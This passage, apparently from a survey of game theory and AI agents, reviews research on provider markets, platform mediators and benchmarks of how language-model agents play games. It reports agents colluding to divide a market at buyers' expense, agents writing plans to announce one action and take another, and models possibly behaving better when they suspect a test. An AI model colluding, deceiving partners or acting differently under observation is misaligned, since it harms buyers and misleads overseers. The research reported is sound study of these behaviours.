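This guarantee covers all equilibria, and when ε is zero it removes the selection problem for the user. It weakens quickly as ε grows. If V is 0.9 and ε is 0.2, the user is guaranteed only 0.5. The condition fails when all providers share a bias. If every company wants users to spend more time with its product than is good for them, no weighted average of the companies' goals removes that preference, however many companies enter the market.

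Collina and colleagues also study a user who talks to all the providers before acting. The same bound then holds if a perfectly aligned provider could tell the user which action is best. All these results depend on the providers reaching an equilibrium and on the user knowing how to use their systems. In the selection game, the user must identify the most useful provider, which may be hard when the providers know more about the subject than the user.

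To test whether market alignment is plausible, Collina and colleagues gave a language model 100 variations of a prompt and compared its ratings with a target. On moral scenarios, the best weighted combination of ratings had a mean squared error about 52% lower than the best single variation. On films, where the target was the average human rating, it was over 70% lower. These results support the idea that different errors can cancel out. However, the target ratings for the moral scenarios also came from a model, and the theorem requires a limit on the largest error, which a low average error does not guarantee.

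They also used two methods to compute equilibria for small games with up to six providers, three to five states of the world and three to nine actions. In the first, each provider starts by offering the advice that suits it best. The user picks one offer, and the other providers take turns making better offers until none can gain by making another. The second method searches the pure equilibria for the one worst for the user.

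The user's utility was never below the theoretical bound, and in some cases the worst equilibrium matched the bound exactly. In the games based on film ratings, the user did better at the equilibrium reached by successive offers than at the worst one for about a quarter of the groups of providers. Each successive offer raises the user's utility, because a provider that has lost the user can win them back only with an offer that is better for them. The worst equilibrium is still possible if the providers start there, so a user who can't observe how the market developed should rely only on the bound.

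Adding providers usually helped, and in most cases going from one to two already made a significant difference. The model assumes that each provider acts alone, so it doesn't cover companies that agree to keep their advice equally poor. It also assumes that all users have the same goals.

### Choosing which agent to deploy

Before a company's AI agents interact with anyone else's, the company has to choose a model, a prompt and a set of tools for them. The best choice may depend on what other companies deploy. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, treat this choice as a game in its own right. The players are the companies or people who deploy agents, their strategies are the available agents, and their payoffs are what the agents earn for them minus running costs.

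In one example, two companies use agents to bargain over a contract. Each can choose a strong, expensive model or a cheap one, and the second company can also give its agent a tool that looks up market prices. The tool makes bargaining more efficient but helps the second company claim a larger share. The table shows three of the eight possible outcomes.

| First company, second company | Payoffs | Sum |
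|---|---|---|
| Strong model, strong model without the tool | 3.91, 4.23 | 8.14 |
| Cheap model, cheap model without the tool | 4.62, 3.85 | 8.47 |
| Cheap model, cheap model with the tool | 3.90, 3.90 | 7.80 |

The first company's dominant strategy is to use a cheap model, and the second's is to use a cheap model with the tool. The last row is therefore the only equilibrium, even though both companies would do better with strong models and no tool. The bad outcome is therefore a firm prediction, and the companies have no better equilibrium to coordinate on, so somebody has to change the game.

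Madmon and Tennenholtz propose that a mediator, such as the platform on which the agents meet, should do this. The simplest intervention is to ban the tool. In the only equilibrium under the ban, both companies use cheap models, and the sum rises to 8.47. As with Braess's road, removing an option improves the total. The second company loses 0.05, though, so it has a reason to oppose the ban. The ban also doesn't lead both companies to use strong models, because each would still save money by switching to a cheap one. A platform can enforce a ban only if it controls which tools agents use, and banning a useful tool may discourage innovation.

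Suppose two companies must each choose between ordinary language and a structured format for their agents' messages. If both choose language, the first company gets 5 and the second gets 3. If both choose the structured format, the first gets 3 and the second gets 5. If they choose differently, each gets −2. Both matching choices are equilibria, with a total payoff of 8. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which the companies choose at random and their agents often fail to understand each other, with an expected total of only 11/6.

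The mediator promises a bonus of 8 to any company that chooses language while the other chooses the structured format. If the second company chooses the structured format, the first now gets 6 from language and 3 from the structured format. If the second chooses language, the first gets 5 from language and −2 from the structured format. Language is better in both cases, so it is dominant for the first company, and a similar calculation shows that it is dominant for the second. The only equilibrium is for both to choose language, and in that equilibrium the mediator pays no bonus. Madmon and Tennenholtz cite a general theorem that a mediator can make any equilibrium dominant in this way. The scheme requires that the companies believe the mediator would pay and that the mediator know their payoffs well enough to set the bonus.

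The theorem applies only to outcomes that are already equilibria. In the bargaining example, the first company would gain 0.93 by leaving the outcome with two strong models, and the second would gain 0.81. A mediator using only subsidies would have to keep paying at least 1.74 in total to sustain that outcome, which is an improvement of 0.34 over the original equilibrium.

A mediator can also recommend choices. In the message-format example, it could toss a coin and tell both companies to use language or both to use the structured format. Each company's expected payoff is then 4, which is fairer than always using the format that one of them prefers. Following the recommendation is an equilibrium, because a company that departs from it alone gets −2. But ignoring the coin and always using language is also an equilibrium, so the recommendation doesn't guarantee that the companies will follow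 the coin, whereas the promised bonus leaves only one equilibrium.

| Intervention | Effect in the example | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| Banning the tool | Total rises from 7.80 to 8.47 | The only equilibrium left |
| Promising a bonus | Both companies choose language | The only equilibrium left |
| Recommending by coin toss | Each company expects 4 | One equilibrium among several |

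Players may manipulate a mediator that responds to the available technology. In *The Poisoned Apple Effect* (2026), Eilam Shapira, Roi Reichart and Moshe Tennenholtz describe how a player can gain by releasing a technology that nobody ends up using. The release changes the outcome the regulator expects under one set of market rules, and therefore which rules it chooses.

In an invented example, a regulator chooses between two sets of rules and wants the worse-off company to do as well as possible. The table gives the two companies' equilibrium payoffs.

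| | Before the release | After the release |
|---|---|---|
| Rules X | 4, 4 | 5, 1 |
| Rules Y | 6, 3 | 6, 3 |

At first, the regulator chooses X because it gives both companies a payoff of 4. The first company then releases a tool that it would use at the second company's expense under X, but that is useless under Y. The regulator now expects the second company to get only 1 under X, so it switches to Y. The first company's payoff rises from 4 to 6, the second's falls from 4 to 3, and neither uses the tool.

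In Braess's network, the new road does harm because everyone takes it, so a planner could discover the problem by watching the traffic, but an unused tool leaves no such evidence. If the regulator could ban the tool under X, it could keep X and the first company would gain nothing from the release. If the regulator can only choose between X and Y, Y is the better choice once the tool exists, and the first company can rely on the regulator to choose Y.

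## What language-model agents do in games with good and bad equilibria

A bonus, a ban or a sanction works in theory because each agent chooses the action that gives it the highest payoff. Language models often choose differently, and rewording a prompt can change what they do. Researchers have therefore had models play games with known equilibria and recorded their choices.

### Reaching an equilibrium and reaching a good one

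*GT-HarmBench* turns entries from a public catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 short stories, each built on one of six two-player games. In one story, a defence minister decides whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons while a rival state faces the same decision. Each of the fifteen models tested played against itself, reading the story and picking an action from one side, then separately from the other.

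The equilibrium score is the share of stories in which the two players' choices form a pure Nash equilibrium, and the welfare score is the share in which their choices give them the highest possible total payoff. The average welfare score across models was 61%.

In the 490 Prisoner's Dilemma stories, the equilibrium is mutual defection, so a high equilibrium score is a bad result. Claude 4.5 Opus cooperated on both sides in 98% of the stories and defected on both sides in 1%. The figures for Grok 4.1 Fast were 2% and 91%.

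The 317 stag hunt stories have the same structure as the checking game. Both pure equilibria count towards the equilibrium score, but only the good one counts towards the welfare score. The difference between the scores is therefore the share of stories that ended in the bad equilibrium.

| Model | Good equilibrium | Bad equilibrium | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85% | 3% | 12% |
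| Claude 4.5 Opus | 70% | 19% | 11% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 64% | 6% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 42% | 27% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 26% | 30% | 44% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 20% | 49% | 31% |
| Average of all 15 | 57% | 19% | 24% |

GPT-5 Nano reached an equilibrium in 70% of the stories and Grok 4.1 Fast in 69%, but GPT-5 Nano reached the good equilibrium more than three times as often. A test that scored only equilibrium play would not have shown this difference.

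The story has a large effect. When 14 of the models saw only a table of payoffs, with the actions labelled A and B, they reached the equilibrium in about 91% of the Prisoner's Dilemmas. Claude 4.5 Opus, which had cooperated in almost every story, never reached mutual cooperation in these bare games. In the stag hunts, removing the story helped some models and hurt others. Claude 4.5 Opus rose from reaching the good equilibrium in 70% of games to 90%, while Llama 3.3 70B fell from 84% to 22%. Risk dominance depends only on the payoffs, so it can't explain these changes.

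Focal points may explain part of these results. In the pure coordination games, any matching pair of choices is equally good, and two players choosing at random would match half the time. The models matched in about 85% of these games when they could see the payoffs, but that rate fell by an average of 10.5 percentage points when the order of the options was shuffled. Some of their success therefore came from picking whichever option was listed first.

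Testing models against copies of themselves also overstates how well cooperative models would do against other models. *GT-HarmBench* combined the answers of different models to estimate how mixed pairs would do, which was possible because no prompt identified the other player. The average welfare score fell from 63% to 57% (counting only readable answers), and Claude 4.5 Opus's score fell from 88% to 67%. Most of the loss came from Prisoner's Dilemmas in which a cooperative model was paired with one that defected.

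### Mechanisms written into the prompt

*GT-HarmBench* also tested whether five mechanisms could improve play in six of the models. Each mechanism was a sentence or two added to the story:

- **Message:** the other party says that it will take a certain action.
- **Contract:** the other party has signed a binding agreement to take that action.
- **Mediator:** a respected third party privately recommends an action to the player.
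- **Penalty:** both parties have signed a contract that fines whoever departs from it.
- **Payment:** the other party offers money for a certain action.

The named action was always the player's part in an outcome that is good for both players. Without a mechanism, the six models averaged 0.62 on welfare and 0.44 on equilibrium play. Averaged over the mechanisms, every model's welfare score rose, from an increase of 0.04 for GPT-5 Mini to 0.31 for DeepSeek V3.2. The equilibrium scores changed little, by between −0.01 and +0.04.

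These results are compatible because the effects on equilibrium play differ between games. A pair that moves from mutual defection to mutual cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma leaves an equilibrium. A pair that moves from the safe equilibrium of a stag hunt to the better one is still in equilibrium, and a pair that starts to match after failing to do so enters one. All three changes raise the welfare score, but their effects on the equilibrium score can cancel out.

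The mediator raised the welfare score by 0.31 and lowered the equilibrium score by 0.02, while the contract raised the welfare score by 0.03 and the equilibrium score by 0.10. But the mediator in the prompt does not create a correlated equilibrium, because a player who is told to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma still gains by defecting. The prompt also omits that the other player has received similar advice. Knowing this would make the risky choice sensible in a stag hunt. The welfare gain from the mediator therefore mainly shows that the models tend to follow advice from a respected source.

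The payment results are hard to interpret for a different reason. In the original prompt, the payment makes the action "more profitable for you than any alternative". If a model treats this as true, it is playing a new game in which the paid action is its best choice. But the prompt gives no amount, so the equilibrium score can only use the old payoffs. The score fell by 0.05 under payments, but some of the choices that lowered it may have been best responses to the offer.

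Two of the mechanisms made outcomes worse in Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other. Each driver does best by going straight while the other swerves, and both do worst if they crash. Each player received a message or a contract saying that the other would swerve. The best response to that is to go straight, and if both players do so, they crash. Crashes rose from 6% of games to 26% with the message and 38% with the contract. A designer who wants to steer agents with promises should therefore first check that the promised outcome is an equilibrium.

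### Roles that outweigh payoffs

Some developers give each agent a persona, a short description of who it represents and what it wants. *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (Manoranjan and Gaikwad, 2026) tests how personas affect play in an environmental policy game. An industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen each choose between two actions. In the "Green Transition", they respectively choose clean production, regulation, a campaign and green products. In the "Tragedy of the Commons", they choose pollution, no regulation, no campaign and cheap products.

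The Green Transition is an equilibrium in 41 of the study's 53 scenarios, for example because a heavy carbon tax makes pollution unprofitable. The Tragedy is an equilibrium in the other 12. In one of these, an embargo on green technology makes clean production impossible. Manoranjan and Gaikwad varied whether the agents had personas and whether they saw the full payoff table. Each of four open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, played every scenario five times under each of the four resulting conditions, for a total of 4,240 games.

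With personas, the models almost never reached the Tragedy equilibrium, even when the payoff table showed that it was an equilibrium. Every equilibrium they did reach was the Green Transition. Only the two Qwen models reached the Tragedy equilibrium often, and only when they had no personas and were shown the payoffs. Under those conditions, they reached it in 65–90% of the relevant games. Llama-8B played almost the same way under every condition, and Mistral-7B became less consistent without personas.

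Removing personas also reduced how often Qwen-32B reached an equilibrium in the Green Transition scenarios, from 96.1% to 16.6%. An agent that followed its payoffs would have done well there too, so the Qwen results do not establish that models follow payoffs once personas are removed. Perhaps a bare payoff table makes this model favour selfish-looking actions whatever the incentives, though these figures cannot confirm that.

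The Tragedy is also easier to avoid than it sounds, because it occurs only if all four agents play their parts. An activist that always campaigns is enough to prevent it. Even if each agent independently played its part 90% of the time, all four would do so in only 66% of games. A low rate of Tragedy is therefore weak evidence that the group as a whole protected the environment. In the embargo scenario, an industrialist that chose clean production would be ignoring a fact about its situation, so it would be a poor model for anyone using the simulation to predict how real companies would behave.

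### Sellers that divide a market

In the games discussed so far, an outcome that is good for the players is usually good for everyone, but in a market, sellers can gain at the buyers' expense. In 2026, Pierucci and colleagues used such a market to test their governance graph, the public system of warnings, fines and suspensions described earlier.

The experiment uses Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price adjusts until everything sells. Two firms, each run by a language model, repeatedly choose how much of each of two goods to produce. The setup follows a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which each firm could make one good for 40 a unit and the other for 50, and its rival had the opposite costs. If the firms together produce Q units of a good, its price is 100 − Q/2.

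The table shows three possible outcomes calculated from these numbers. The last column uses Pierucci and colleagues' collusion scale, from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe).

| What the firms do | Price of each good | Each firm's profit | Buyers' surplus | Collusion tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compete (one-round Nash equilibrium) | 63.3 | 1,444 | 2,689 | 0 |
| Each sells only its cheaper good | 70 | 1,800 | 1,800 | 4 |
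| Each sells 30 units of both goods | 70 | 1,500 | 1,800 | 0 |

Dividing the market, as in the second row, is not an equilibrium if the firms meet only once, because a firm would gain 200 by selling 20 units of its rival's good. In a repeated game, though, the rival can respond by competing again, which would cost the firm 356 in every later round. When nobody knows which round will be the last, as in Lin's experiment, this threat can make division an equilibrium too. The repeated game then has one equilibrium that is better for buyers and another that is better for sellers.

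Pierucci and colleagues compared three sets of rules: one with no restrictions, one that added a written ban on collusion to each firm's prompt, and one that enforced a ban through the governance graph. They ran 90 games under each set, with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash playing against copies of themselves and against each other.

Without restrictions, the average tier was 3.1 and half the games reached the severe tier. The written ban brought no reliable improvement. With enforcement, the average tier fell to 1.8 and the share of severe cases to 5.6%.

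Equilibrium analysis would predict this for firms that care only about profit. A written ban changes no payoffs, so any equilibrium in which firms divide the market remains an equilibrium, while a large enough fine removes the gain from collusion. But the enforced version also sent each firm a notice every round about its current standing, the possible penalties and how to recover, whereas the written ban was a fixed text. Some of the difference may therefore come from the notices rather than the fines, and comparing the three sets of rules cannot separate the two effects.

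Enforcement also didn't bring the firms all the way to the competitive equilibrium, since an average tier of 1.8 is close to "moderate". The tiers measure how far the firms divide the market, not what buyers pay. In the third row of the table, the tier is 0 because both firms simply produce less, but buyers are as badly off as under a complete division, and each firm still earns more than by competing. A fall in the tier is good evidence that firms stopped dividing the market, but a regulator would also need to look at prices.

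### Announcements that agents break

Agents that can talk before they act might agree on the good equilibrium. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, ICML 2026) tested whether models do what they announce. In each round, five agents write private plans, take turns announcing an action, and then choose what to do. Afterwards they see everyone's actions and rate how much they trust each other. The announcements are what economists call cheap talk, because they bind nobody and don't directly affect payoffs.

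The study had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick play six games. It covered 126 combinations of game and group, each with 20 trials of ten rounds, for a total of about 126,000 individual turns.

In one game, Weakest Link, each agent chooses an effort from 0 to 5 and receives

3 × (lowest effort in the group) − 2 × (own effort).

If everyone chooses the same level k, each gets k. An agent that alone raises its effort by one level loses 2 and gains nothing, and one that alone lowers it by one level saves 2 but loses 3. Every shared level is therefore an equilibrium, and 5 is the best one. The game is like the checking game with five reviewers and six levels of care.

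In another game, the Diner's Dilemma, five people split a restaurant bill equally. The expensive dish is worth 5 more than the cheap one to the person who eats it. It also costs 6 more, but that person pays 1.2 of the difference. Ordering the expensive dish is therefore dominant, and in the only equilibrium everyone orders it and gets a payoff of 2, although each would get 3 if everyone ordered the cheap one.

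The table shows the results for groups made up of a single model.

| Model | Diner's Dilemma: announcements broken | Diner's Dilemma: average payoff | Weakest Link: announcements broken | Weakest Link: average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 96.7% | 2.00 | 15.3% | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.7% | 2.00 | 0% | 5.00 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 98.4% | 2.99 | 25.0% | 2.44 |

In the Diner's Dilemma, greater honesty did not bring higher payoffs. GPT-5.2 agents repeatedly announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. Claude agents all did the same in the first round, then mostly announced the expensive dish and ordered it, which made them more honest but no better off. Llama agents announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one. They had almost the largest possible integrity gap but earned the best payoffs, at an outcome that is not an equilibrium.

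Agents have more reason to be honest in Weakest Link. An agent that plans a high effort wants the others to believe it, and if they match that effort, its best response is to do what it announced. GPT-5.2 and Claude both broke fewer announcements in this game than in any other. Claude agents reached the best equilibrium in all 200 rounds. GPT-5.2 agents became more honest, breaking 57% of their announcements in the first round and 11% in the last, but their average payoff never rose above 0.80. Announcements can therefore make behaviour easier to predict without leading agents to announce the best action.

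Agents that reach a good equilibrium with copies of themselves may also fail to reach one with other models. When one GPT-5.2 agent joined four Claude agents in Weakest Link, it averaged 3.79 if it spoke first and 4.76 if it spoke last, after hearing the others. With two GPT-5.2 agents and three Claude agents, the GPT-5.2 agents averaged only 0.48 and the Claude agents 0.62. One agent's low effort is enough to hurt the whole group, as in the ten-reviewer checking game.

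In El Farol, a game about a bar that is fun only when fewer than half the group go, Llama agents reached neither an equilibrium nor high welfare. They announced that they would go, but almost always they all stayed home, so each got about 0. Any one of them could have gained 10 by going.

Agents had planned most of their broken announcements. In the games with the most broken announcements, over 90% of them followed a written plan to announce one action and take another. In a game where one agent has to volunteer for the group, however, GPT-5.2 had planned only 4.5% of its broken announcements. Shi and colleagues note that a written plan may not reflect how the model reached its decision. The instructions may also have encouraged planned deception, because they asked each agent to maximize its outcome and to state its intended action and its announcement separately. Later prompts reminded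 the agent of its plan.

Payoffs in mixed groups could be very unequal. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents in the Diner's Dilemma averaged 0.02, compared with 2.62 for the others, and speaking last did not help it. Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treats announcements as commitments while the other models treat them as cheap talk. This explanation doesn't fit the all-Llama groups, whose members heard each other announce the expensive dish and still ordered the cheap one. It also doesn't easily explain why two Llama agents among three GPT-5.2 agents earned 2.85 more than their partners. The mix of models seems to matter in ways that tests of each model alone would not reveal.

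Higher trust did not mean higher welfare either. When Claude and GPT-5.2 agents played the Diner's Dilemma together, they soon began honestly announcing that they would order the expensive dish. Their trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 on a five-point scale, but each kept earning the equilibrium payoff of 2.

### Textbook games and older models

All four experiments use small games whose equilibria a student could find by hand. *GT-HarmBench* argues that a failure in such a clear setting is informative. That seems right, but success is less reassuring, because agents at work may face unequal partners, hidden information and far more than two options. *GT-HarmBench* may also understate how well agents can cooperate, because its games last a single round and give players no chance to build a reputation or respond to bad behaviour.

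GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash also correctly named the type of game behind a story about 97% of the time, even though the stories avoid the vocabulary of game theory. A model that defects when given a bare Prisoner's Dilemma may be working out its best response or repeating the standard textbook answer. Testing it on an unfamiliar game with the same payoffs would help distinguish the two.

A model might also behave better because it suspects a test. An automated check of 2,666 reasoning records or summaries from *GT-HarmBench* flagged such suspicion in only 0.34% of them, but it could only detect suspicions that the model wrote down. The stakes were fictional in any case, since no model gained or lost anything when a prompt described a fine, a payment or a war.

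Chance is a smaller worry, at least for *GT-HarmBench*. When 13 of the models each played 278 of the stories five times, their welfare scores typically varied by less than two points between runs. But the figures cannot predict how other models will behave. Newer systems have replaced many of those tested, and *GT-HarmBench* found no clear relationship between a model's general capability and its welfare score, so developers have little reason to assume that a stronger successor will choose better equilibria. They would have to run the games again with the models and combinations they intend to use. Some of the old results can no longer be checked, because the providers of Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro withdrew both models before the repeat runs.
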